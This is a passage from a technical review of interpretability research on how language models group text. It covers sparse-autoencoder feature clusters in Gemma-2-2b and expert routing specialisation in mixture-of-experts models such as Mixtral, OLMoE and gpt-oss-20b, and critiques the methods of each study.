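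Here $b$ is a constant vector, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i$ is the feature's activity on that token. Li and colleagues used an existing SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, a small decoder from Google. The SAE has about 16,000 features, and an average of 41 are active on each token. They wanted to know whether features that tend to be active in the same documents also have similar directions.

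### How the features form groups

The researchers ran 50,000 documents from the Pile through the model, using at most 1,024 tokens of each, and split the text into blocks of 256 tokens. They counted two features as co-occurring if both had an activity above 1 somewhere in the same block, even on different tokens.

To measure how closely two features go together, they used the phi coefficient, which is the correlation between two yes-or-no variables:

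$$\phi = \frac{m_{11}m_{00} - m_{10}m_{01}}{\sqrt{(m_{11}+m_{10})(m_{01}+m_{00})(m_{11}+m_{01})(m_{10}+m_{00})}}$$

Here $m_{11}$ is the number of blocks in which both features are active, $m_{00}$ the number in which neither is, and $m_{10}$ and $m_{01}$ the numbers in which only one is. They also tried four other measures, including Jaccard similarity, which is the number of blocks with both features active divided by the number with at least one active. The table compares phi and Jaccard for two invented pairs of features in 1,000 blocks.

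| Features | Blocks with each | Blocks with both | Phi | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semicolons and indentation | 100 | 80 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Commas and full stops | 900 | 810 | 0.00 | 0.82 |

Commas and full stops share many blocks only because both are common. Phi allows for this and Jaccard does not.

Spectral clustering then divided the features into two or three groups, which Li and colleagues call lobes, by analogy with the brain. Of the five measures, phi gave the lobes that best matched the features' directions, but all five produced a lobe for code and mathematics.

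### Whether the lobes match the features' directions

Li and colleagues tested in two ways whether the lobes match the features' directions. First, they clustered the features again by the cosine similarity of their directions and compared these clusters with the lobes using adjusted mutual information, which corrects for chance agreement. The score was 954 standard deviations above the scores for randomly shuffled labels. Second, they trained a linear classifier on 80% of the features to predict a feature's lobe from its direction. On the remaining features, its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above that of classifiers trained on random directions.

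These figures rule out chance, but they don't mean the match is close. For two equal groupings of 16,000 features, shuffling the labels typically changes the adjusted mutual information by about 0.00006. A score 954 standard deviations above chance would therefore be about 0.06, where 1 is a perfect match. This fits the first version of the paper, in which Li and colleagues plotted the score on an axis that ends near 0.06. Two groupings would get this score if they agreed on about 64% of the features, compared with 50% by chance.

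The classifier seems to have done better, as probes often do. The plot of its accuracy has an axis that runs from 0.5 (chance for two lobes) to about 0.8.

Random directions are also a weak baseline. Two features with similar directions tend to respond to similar hidden states, so they are often active on the same token, which counts as sharing a block. Counting only pairs that are active on different tokens would show how much of the match depends on the wider document. Features with similar directions co-occurred more than random pairs, but the relation was stronger in layer 12 than in layer 0, where many features correspond to single tokens. This difference suggests that context matters.

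Li and colleagues do not explain why the features are arranged this way. According to Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, the usual theory, superposition, doesn't explain it either. In that theory, a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. The theory does not predict, for example, that the features for the days of the week form a circle.

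### What the three lobes correspond to

To find out what each lobe covers, Li and colleagues ran 10,000 Pile documents through the model. For each block, they recorded which lobe had the largest share of its features active, then added up the results for each of the Pile's subsets.

With two lobes, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose lobe mainly split in two. One part was more active on short texts and dialogue, such as chat comments and parliamentary proceedings, and the other on scientific papers.

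Register describes this division better than topic or source. The dialogue lobe is the best evidence, because chat rooms and parliaments differ in subject, source and formality, but people address one another in both. A single source can't explain a lobe that covers several subsets. The scientific lobe is ambiguous, since papers share an academic style as well as scientific subjects. Code and mathematics have different purposes, so their lobe may reflect the symbols they share more than a common register.

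The evidence is limited because the only labels were the names of the Pile's subsets, in which topic, source and register are correlated. Popular articles about mathematics would help separate these explanations. Topic would be the better explanation if the articles activated mostly the code and mathematics lobe, and notation or register would be if they activated one of the prose lobes. Text length could also partly explain the dialogue lobe. Recording only the most active lobe hides narrow margins, such as when 2.1% of one lobe's features are active and 2.0% of another's.

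### Why co-occurrence favours properties of whole documents

Suppose a share $q$ of the blocks is code. Feature $i$ is active in a share $a_i$ of the code blocks and $b_i$ of the others, and within each kind of block the features are active independently. The covariance between features $i$ and $j$ is then

$$q(1-q)(a_i-b_i)(a_j-b_j)$$

Phi is this covariance divided by the product of the two features' standard deviations. It is positive whenever both features are more common in code, or both less common, even if their meanings are unrelated. In the next table, the values are invented and half of the blocks are code.

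| Feature | Active in code blocks | Active in other blocks | Phi with semicolons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semicolons | 80% | 10% | 1 |
| The word "return" | 60% | 5% | 0.41 |
| Commas | 97% | 99% | −0.05 |

The features for semicolons and "return" are grouped together because both are typical of code. The comma feature is active in almost every block, so it is only weakly associated with either. This helps explain why the lobes differ from the susceptibility clusters, which often group single tokens by role. If each block were one token long, two features could co-occur only on the same token, and the groups would probably be closer to roles.

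The formula is the same whether the blocks differ in topic, website or language, or in being code or prose. Counting co-occurrence in long blocks therefore favours properties of whole documents, but not register over topic. With only two or three groups, the division will tend to follow the largest differences in the corpus. These are likely to be notation and register in a mixture of programs, chat and research papers, but more likely topic in a corpus of medical papers alone.

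### The narrow meaning of single features

The three lobes contain an average of more than 5,000 features each, and a single feature usually has a much narrower meaning than a lobe. *Position* (2025), a paper on the uses of SAEs, defines an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. For example, Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues features, describes one that responds to unsupervised clustering methods. It is active on 0.288% of tokens and makes the model more likely to output words such as "kmeans" and "clustering".

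That feature concerns a topic, but others concern register or something else. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists features for slang and informal speech, dramatic confrontations in action films, and text stuck in a repetitive loop.

Girrbach and Akata (2025) take a different view in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*. They derive the SAE training objective from a topic model for embeddings that is inspired by latent Dirichlet allocation, and conclude that the features are thematic components. But a "topic" in such models is a pattern of words that tend to occur together, and it need not correspond to a subject. For example, some of Gururangan and colleagues' word-frequency clusters looked more like registers.

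### Features as descriptions of documents

Jiang and colleagues used SAE features to describe whole documents. They ran each document through Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B and recorded each feature's highest activation on any token. Of the SAE's 65,536 features, 61,521 already had short descriptions, and the researchers used a language model to rewrite some of these.

One use of these features is to compare two datasets by calculating, for each feature, the share of documents in which it is active in each dataset and subtracting one share from the other. The researchers tested this on film descriptions of different genres and on chatbot answers rewritten in different tones. GPT-5 rated from 0 to 1 how well the five features with the largest differences matched the known difference. The average rating was 0.75 for genre and 0.80 for tone, so the features could be used to identify differences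 in both subject and style.

The features also show how a source can combine topic and register. In a sample of 5,000 Pile documents, Jiang and colleagues looked for features that often occurred together despite having unrelated descriptions. Features for questions and answers occurred with features for software, in texts that resembled Stack Exchange discussions. Biographical features occurred with features for category labels, because Wikipedia articles list their categories. A cluster of documents with both question-and-answer and software features would match a register (questions and answers), a topic (software) and a source (Stack Exchange).

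To cluster documents, the researchers recorded only which features were present in each one, measured the Jaccard similarity of every pair, and applied spectral clustering. On film descriptions, the resulting clusters differed clearly from those of an ordinary embedding model.

| Clusters from embeddings | Clusters from SAE features |
|---|---|
| Soldiers and war | Begins with "A" or "An" |
| Unlikely bonds and romance | Begins with a number, often about a pair or small group |
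| Science fiction and fantasy | Begins by naming the main character |
| Personal and family drama | Begins with the setting or period |
| Crime and detection | Begins with "The story of" |

The embedding clusters group texts by subject, while the SAE clusters group them by phrasing. All the texts are short plot summaries with the same purpose, so these differences in phrasing are not differences in register. The paper also reports identical accuracy and tightness scores for the two sets of clusters, presumably by mistake, so only the cluster descriptions are useful for comparing them.

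The two methods differed less on the Pile, where the documents vary much more. With 50 clusters, Jiang and colleagues found that both methods gave similar kinds of description. The SAE clusters included court citations, descriptions of animal species, news reports on politics and society, and technical questions with code. Most of these combine a subject with a kind of text.

For a more controlled test, the researchers had a language model write 960 news paragraphs that varied independently in topic, sentiment, period (past, present or future) and style (factual or narrative). They kept only the features whose descriptions were relevant to one of these properties and clustered the paragraphs by those features. The clusters matched the chosen property more precisely than clusters from two embedding models did. The embedding models' clusters followed topic, even when one model had instructions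 to use another property.

This shows that SAE features contain information about topic and style that researchers can separate. It doesn't show whether topic or style would dominate if the researchers hadn't chosen the property in advance. The clusters also depend on which features the SAE has. Jiang and colleagues note that if an SAE has many features for sadness and few for surprise, the clusters may separate kinds of sadness rather than sadness from surprise. Their SAE was trained on chatbot conversations, so it may make finer distinctions in chat than in other text.

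### Clustering activations directly

*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) clusters a model's hidden states without an SAE, processing the states of single tokens one batch at a time. A state joins the region of the nearest stored example if it lies within a set distance, and otherwise becomes a new example with its own region. The process stops when a whole batch produces no new regions, so the data determine how many there are.

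Rumbelow counted the regions in Gemma-2-2B for three kinds of text, using the same distance for all three at each layer.

| Text | Layer 4 | Layer 12 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 58 | 73 | 89 |
| Mathematics | 50 | 62 | 54 |
| Code | 44 | 42 | 42 |

Chat produced the most regions and code the fewest at every layer, and the gap between them grew with depth. This is consistent with later layers making more distinctions within conversation. But the chat data may cover more subjects than the short programming tasks, which could also explain its higher counts. The counts don't show whether chat and code occupy different regions, so they can't confirm the division into lobes. The stopping rule adds some uncertainty, because the code run at layer 4 ended after only 13,755 tokens and Rumbelow did not test a longer wait.

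These regions overlap only weakly with SAE features. Rumbelow took up to 100 of the highest-scoring tokens for each region and each feature and measured their overlap with an F1 score. At layer 12, the F1 score of a region's best match averaged 0.25 to 0.34, depending on the settings, and at most 20% of regions had a match above 0.5. Gordon and colleagues found matches for about half of their susceptibility clusters, but they used a looser criterion.

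The overlap may be weak partly because each token belongs to only one region, while dozens of SAE features can be active on it. In a program for hospital records, the word "return" could activate separate features for the keyword, for programming and for medicine. Direct clustering assigns the word to a region based on whichever property affects its hidden state most, which may be its role in the line of code. Rumbelow mentions grammatical regions that contain many kinds of token. Direct clusters of single tokens, like susceptibility clusters, can therefore follow role instead of topic, source or register.

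## Which experts a mixture-of-experts model sends each text to

Many recent language models contain a learned grouping that researchers can study without running a clustering algorithm. In a mixture-of-experts model, several parallel feed-forward networks, called experts, replace the usual single one in a layer, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The experts are parts of one model and train together, unlike the separate models that Gururangan and colleagues trained on preset clusters. Most experts stay idle on any given token, so the model can have many more weights without much more computation.

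The router is usually a single matrix $W_r$. It multiplies a token's hidden state $x$ to give one score per expert, and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

$$g_i(x) = \frac{\exp\big((W_r x)_i\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((W_r x)_j\big)}$$

The layer then runs only the $k$ experts with the largest weights, a set $\mathcal{T}$, and adds up their weighted outputs:

$$y = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} g_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

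A mixture-of-experts model picks experts for each token, so a text as a whole is not assigned to any one group of experts. For example, gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, picks 4 of 32 experts for every token at each of its 24 layers. To find out what these choices correspond to, researchers add them up over many tokens and compare the totals for different kinds of text.

### Routing preference

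Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, measure how strongly an expert $E_i$ favours a subset $u$ of the data by its routing preference:

$$\frac{p(u \mid E_i)}{p(u)}$$

The ratio divides the share of the expert's tokens that come from the subset by the subset's share of all tokens. A value of 1 means that the subset makes up the same share of the expert's tokens as it does of all tokens.

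Suppose a collection has a million tokens, a quarter each from medicine, code, law and news. The table shows three invented experts that each receive 125,000 tokens, with routing preferences in brackets.

| What the expert handles | Medicine | Code | Law | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical text | 95,000 (3.04) | 10,000 (0.32) | 10,000 (0.32) | 10,000 (0.32) |
| Injuries, variable names, case citations and surnames | 35,000 (1.12) | 30,000 (0.96) | 28,000 (0.90) | 32,000 (1.02) |
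| Commas | 31,000 (0.99) | 31,000 (0.99) | 32,000 (1.02) | 31,000 (0.99) |

Medicine supplies 76% of the first expert's tokens and 25% of all tokens, so the expert's preference for medicine is 3.04, the ratio of the two. The second expert handles four unrelated things. Most are each typical of one subset, but together they are spread almost evenly across the subsets. The third expert has a single clear role that occurs in every subset. The second and third experts both have preferences near 1, so this measure can't distinguish them.

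Preferences also have an upper limit. The same ratio equals the share of medicine's tokens that reach the expert (38%) divided by the share of all tokens that do (12.5%). The first share can't exceed 100%, so an expert that handles 12.5% of all tokens can't have a preference above 8. Preferences can therefore be stronger in a model with many rarely used experts than in one with a few busy experts.

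### Mixtral and OLMoE

In an early analysis of this kind, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024, *Mixtral of Experts*) studied Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral AI that uses two of eight experts per token. They counted how often each expert received tokens from different subsets of the Pile, at the first, middle and last layers. They were surprised to find no obvious pattern by topic. The model used the experts in very similar proportions for arXiv papers, biology abstracts from PubMed and philosophy papers. The proportions differed slightly only for computer-generated maths exercises, which the researchers attribute to the exercises' artificial and narrow language.

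The arXiv, PubMed and philosophy texts differ in both topic and source, so a difference in expert use could have come from either. The lack of a difference is easier to interpret, because a large effect of topic or source on which experts Mixtral uses should have changed the proportions, unless the two effects happened to cancel. The comparison is less informative about register, because all three subsets are academic writing.

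Single tokens showed clearer patterns. Indentation in code always went to the same experts, particularly in the first and last layers, and the pieces of a word such as "self" in Python often went to the same expert. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the router follows syntax to some extent, but they based this on a few highlighted passages and did not measure it. The pattern resembles the grammatical clusters of single-token predictions in Pythia.

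In the middle layer, 24% to 28% of consecutive tokens had the same first-choice expert, depending on the subset, compared with 12.5% by chance. Grammar doesn't easily explain this, because neighbouring words usually have different grammatical roles. The router may also respond to something that neighbouring tokens share but that varies within each subset, such as the subject of a passage.

Other models seem to specialise more. *OLMoE* (2024) describes an open model that uses 8 of 64 experts per token, and analyses its specialisation by domain and vocabulary. The grouping forms early in training. After 40% of training, up to about 80% of the expert choices matched the final model's, compared with 12.5% for random choices. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) cites OLMoE as an example of a model using markedly different experts for different domains,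 and describes Mixtral as an exception.

The OLMoE paper suggests that Mixtral's experts differ so little because of sparse upcycling, in which developers create the experts by copying the feed-forward network of an ordinary trained model. The paper doesn't test this. Mixtral also has less room to show specialisation, because an average expert handles a quarter of all tokens, so its share of any one kind of text can be at most 4 times its overall share. In OLMoE the limit is 8 times.

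### One broad domain or many small ones

Lasy and colleagues repeated the Mixtral analysis on gpt-oss-20b, using about 10 million tokens from 16 Pile subsets, to decide between two hypotheses. The domain specialisation hypothesis is that each expert covers one coherent domain, such as medical text, while the superposed specialisation hypothesis is that each expert covers many small, largely unrelated domains. Text contains far more of these small domains than a layer has experts, so an expert must handle several in either case, and the hypotheses differ on whether those are related.

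At all three layers the researchers plotted, most preferences were close to 1. A few experts strongly favoured GitHub or arXiv. If each expert had a coherent domain that matched a Pile subset, most preferences would be near zero and a few would be many times higher than 1. Weak preferences fit the second hypothesis because, as the table shows, an expert that handles injuries, variable names, case citations and surnames draws tokens from every subset.

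But an expert for commas, which has a single coherent role, would produce the same result. Lasy and colleagues acknowledge that the real domains may cut across the Pile's subsets or follow syntax. Looking at experts one at a time can also hide a grouping. For example, a model with four experts might send half of its code tokens to experts 1 and 2 and half to 3 and 4, but half of its prose tokens to 1 and 3 and half to 2 and 4. Every expert would have a preference of exactly 1 for both code and prose, although the pair of experts would always show whether a token came from code or prose. Lasy and colleagues suggest studying such combinations in future work.

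They tested the hypotheses more directly with SAE features. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it. They had a language model describe each feature, embedded the descriptions, and sorted them into about 50 clusters. An expert's 20 features fell into an average of 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, compared with about 16.6 if the features were placed at random.

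The researchers take this as evidence for superposed specialisation, because they expect a coherent domain to occupy one cluster. That standard is strict, since a purely medical expert might have features for anatomy, drugs and hospital administration, and these could easily fall into different clusters when there are 50. The result rules out very narrow experts, but it also shows that the features of one expert are more closely related than a random selection.

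The descriptions of individual experts are more persuasive, because some experts respond to text that no single topic, source or register covers. One expert in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b responds to words for injuries such as "bruised", to code and scientific notation, to the ends of brand names, and to electronic components such as diodes. Another handles both instructions to a C compiler and the names of herbs and spices.

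Lasy and colleagues give two reasons why training might produce experts like these. First, two small domains that rarely occur together can share an expert's weights without much interference, whereas related domains would interfere more because they are often active at the same time. Second, developers usually add a load-balancing penalty that discourages the router from using some experts much more than others. If a training batch contains mostly code, the router can keep the penalty low only by spreading the code over many experts.

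The second argument depends on how developers apply the penalty. OLMoE trained on batches of 4 million tokens, which would normally contain thousands of documents on many subjects. Balancing over so much text would still let medical tokens go to a few experts, as long as enough other tokens went to the rest. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick mention an experiment in which balancing within small batches removed specialisation by topic. How much a model specialises may therefore depend on how its developers trained it, and a result for gpt-oss-20b need not hold for other models.

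There is also evidence that experts do have preferred domains. Lasy and colleagues cite work by other researchers in which a model kept most of its ability to write code after half its experts were removed, and work that found experts favouring particular languages. They reply that these results show an expert helps with a task or language, but not that it does nothing else. This is a fair reply to the claim that an expert has only one domain, but it doesn't rule out weaker specialisation, in which an expert with many roles still receives two or three times as much of one kind of text as of others.

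### Routing and hidden states

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick argue that specialisation comes from a model's hidden states rather than from its router. The router multiplies a hidden state by a matrix, so for two tokens with hidden states $x$ and $x'$,

$$\lVert W_r x - W_r x' \rVert \le \lVert W_r \rVert \, \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

where $\lVert W_r \rVert$ is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. If the two hidden states are close, their scores must be close too, and the tokens will usually go to the same experts. The researchers prove a tighter version of this bound and confirm the pattern in five models.

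OLMoE's router reduces a hidden state of 2,048 numbers to 64 scores, so very different hidden states can receive the same scores. The paper's plots contain many pairs of tokens with different hidden states and similar scores, although its abstract calls similar hidden states both necessary and sufficient for similar routing. A hidden state may therefore contain clear information about topic that a probe could read but that doesn't affect routing.

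Tian, Xu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, found in six models that the regions of hidden states belonging to different experts overlap heavily. Routing was still selective, because the experts a router chose fitted a token's hidden state better than alternative sets did.

If routing follows hidden states, it should depend on context as well as on the token. However, *OpenMoE* (2024) reported that many tokens in an earlier open model always went to the same few experts, whatever the context. The experts specialised little by broad domain or programming language, and somewhat more by natural language. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick think this model had not been trained for long enough. They found that gpt-oss-20b sent the word "apple" to similar experts in everyday and programming contexts in the first layer, but to increasingly different experts in later layers.

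Lasy and colleagues predicted which experts a middle layer would send each token to in OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b, and scored the predictions by F1. In OLMoE, predictions from a table of the experts each token usually goes to scored 0.56, and predictions from SAE features scored 0.74. In gpt-oss-20b, the scores were 0.30 and 0.73. Token identity alone therefore accounts for much of the routing in OLMoE and considerably less in gpt-oss-20b.

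Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, studied a small model with 1,024 very simple experts in each of eight layers. They trained it only on Wikipedia articles, so the data source did not vary and the register barely did. The router separated function words from content words at every layer, even when the words were equally frequent, and this syntactic division became stronger with depth. Context also affected which experts the router chose. The experts chosen for "bank" in "muddy river bank" and in "The central bank" had an overlap of 14%, which is the overlap between two sets of four that share one expert.

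About 15% of the model's experts had a single clear category, such as European capitals, numbers or words like "before" and "after". The researchers identified these categories from the words each expert makes more likely, and confirmed some by intervention. For example, blocking one geographic expert lowered the probability of geographic words by 23%. These categories describe an expert's effect on the next word, not which texts the model sends to it. An expert for capitals could process articles about football, war or architecture, so it would not correspond to a document's topic.

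### Datasets and solutions to the same problem

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick also compared whole texts, using 100 passages of general web text from OpenWebText and 100 from Nemotron-CC-Math, a collection of web pages about mathematics. Texts with more similar average hidden states used more similar experts, and pairs of texts from different datasets tended to be less similar than pairs from the same one. The researchers suggest that this explains earlier reports of experts specializing in particular domains. But the two datasets differ in topic, notation and processing, so the comparison doesn't show which of these differences affects the choice of experts.

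Another of their experiments comes closer to separating content from source. They ran three mixture-of-experts models on solutions that 60 language models had written to 30 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition. For each solution, they identified the most-used experts that together handled 80% of the tokens, then used Jaccard similarity to measure how much these sets of experts overlapped between pairs of solutions.

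Solutions to the same problem by different writers overlapped by about 60%, as did solutions to different problems by the same writer. Repeated attempts at one problem by one writer overlapped considerably more. If the writer counts as the source, source affected routing about as much as the specific problem did. All the texts are competition mathematics, so the comparison doesn't show whether broad topic affects routing. It also included no pairs that differed in both problem and writer, so it can't show how much sharing just one of them adds to the overlap.

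Measured expert use also depends on when the measurement is made. While reading its input, gpt-oss-20b used nearly the same experts in its later layers for a difficult exam question and a Wikipedia passage about Wimbledon, but the experts diverged once it began to write an answer. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suggest that the later layers reflect the output the model is about to produce, which in this model begins much the same way whatever the question. Experiments that only run existing text through a model, such as the Pile comparisons, could therefore underestimate how much its experts specialise.

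### Experts shared across exam subjects

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, make the strongest case against the idea that experts specialize by domain. They tested OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B on MMLU's multiple-choice questions and sorted the 57 subjects into nine domains, such as physics, humanities, and business and law. The questions share a source and format, so "domain" here means topic, and the comparison is cleaner than one between Pile subsets.

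Wang, Xu and colleagues ranked the experts in each layer by average routing weight for each domain and kept as many as the model uses per token. The Jaccard similarity between two domains' sets of experts averaged about 0.87 in all three models. In OLMoE, this means two domains shared roughly seven and a half of their eight experts, while random sets would share one on average. The researchers call the experts that nearly every domain uses a "standing committee". They conclude from examples that these experts handle syntax and the structure of reasoning, while the others supply subject knowledge.

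The method probably exaggerates how much different subjects share experts. By default, the researchers recorded the routing only at the last token of each question. In any subject, the token after a multiple-choice question is usually a letter such as A or B. If later layers reflect the next token, their routing should be similar for law and physics. Any fixed wording at the end of the questions would add to the effect. Averaging also favours general experts, because an expert with a moderate weight on every question can rank above one with a large weight on a few.

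The result is therefore good evidence that the model uses some experts for every subject, and weaker evidence that topic has little effect on which other experts it uses. It is also compatible with the geometric account. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suggest that the committee reflects information that all the hidden states share, such as the common structure of the questions.

### Domains among the neurons inside experts

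In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined the individual neurons inside experts. Each expert in the models they studied has 512 to 1,536 neurons, and each neuron adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the output. They scored a neuron's importance for a domain by the size of its contributions, taking into account how much weight the router gives its expert. They then selected the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer, and repeated the analysis with smaller and larger selections.

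The researchers used nine groups of texts in six models. The groups cover chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese, each as free text and as multiple-choice questions, plus code. When the researchers split each group in half, the neurons selected using the two halves overlapped by 58% to 74%, depending on the model. The overlap between different groups was 15% to 24%.

These "domains" mix subject, format, language and source. Both halves of a group come from the same datasets, so a high overlap could reflect a dataset's wording or layout as much as its subject. But some of the study's comparisons partly separate these properties. The next table averages the overlaps across the six models and all four selection sizes.

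| Texts compared | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Same group, multiple choice | 67% |
| Same group, free text | 61% |
| Same subject or language, different formats | 35% |
| Different groups, both multiple choice | 21% |
| Different groups, both free text | 15% |
| Expected by chance | 6% |

The medical free text and medical exam questions in the third row share more neurons than two sets of exam questions on different subjects, even though they differ in format and come mostly from different datasets. Source and format can't explain this, so subject must matter, although the shared language of the two Chinese groups raises the average. The large drop from the first two rows to the third shows that format and source, which change together here, also matter a great deal.

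Vocabulary explains only part of the difference. Zhou and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the 6 to 11 tokens that occurred in every half of every group. The gap between within-group and between-group overlap was still 74% to 91% as large. The same tokens therefore depend on different neurons in different contexts.

To connect neurons with routing, the researchers took the neurons they had selected for exactly one domain and calculated each domain's share of them within every expert. They divided this share by the domain's share across the whole layer, which gives a ratio of the same form as routing preference. They called an expert enriched for a domain if the ratio was above 1 by more than chance would explain. They then measured how often the router chose the enriched experts for new texts.

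| Model | Share of experts enriched for a domain | Router's choices on that domain | Router's choices on other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16% | 40% | 14% |
| OLMoE | 17% | 30% | 17% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 23% | 27% | 23% |

The enriched experts received more tokens from their own domain in all six models, but the difference was small in Qwen1.5-MoE. Its developers built it by upcycling a dense model, which fits the explanation suggested for Mixtral, but one more case is weak support.

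Part of the link between neurons and routing comes from the scoring method, because a neuron can contribute only when the router chooses its expert. An expert that receives many medical tokens therefore tends to have more neurons that count as medical. To check this, Zhou and colleagues divided each neuron's score for a domain by the square root of the number of that domain's tokens its expert had received. The difference between a domain's own tokens and others fell from 26 to 12.5 percentage points in Qwen3-30B-A3B and from 13.5 to 6.6 in OLMoE, but remained positive in every model.

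These preferences don't necessarily conflict with the weak ones in gpt-oss-20b. In OLMoE, the enriched experts received their own domain's tokens about 1.8 times as often as other tokens. For any given domain, about five-sixths of the experts were not enriched, so a plot of all the preferences would show most of them near or below 1. Chinese text and exam questions are also more distinctive than many Pile subsets, so a difference was more likely to appear among the nine groups.
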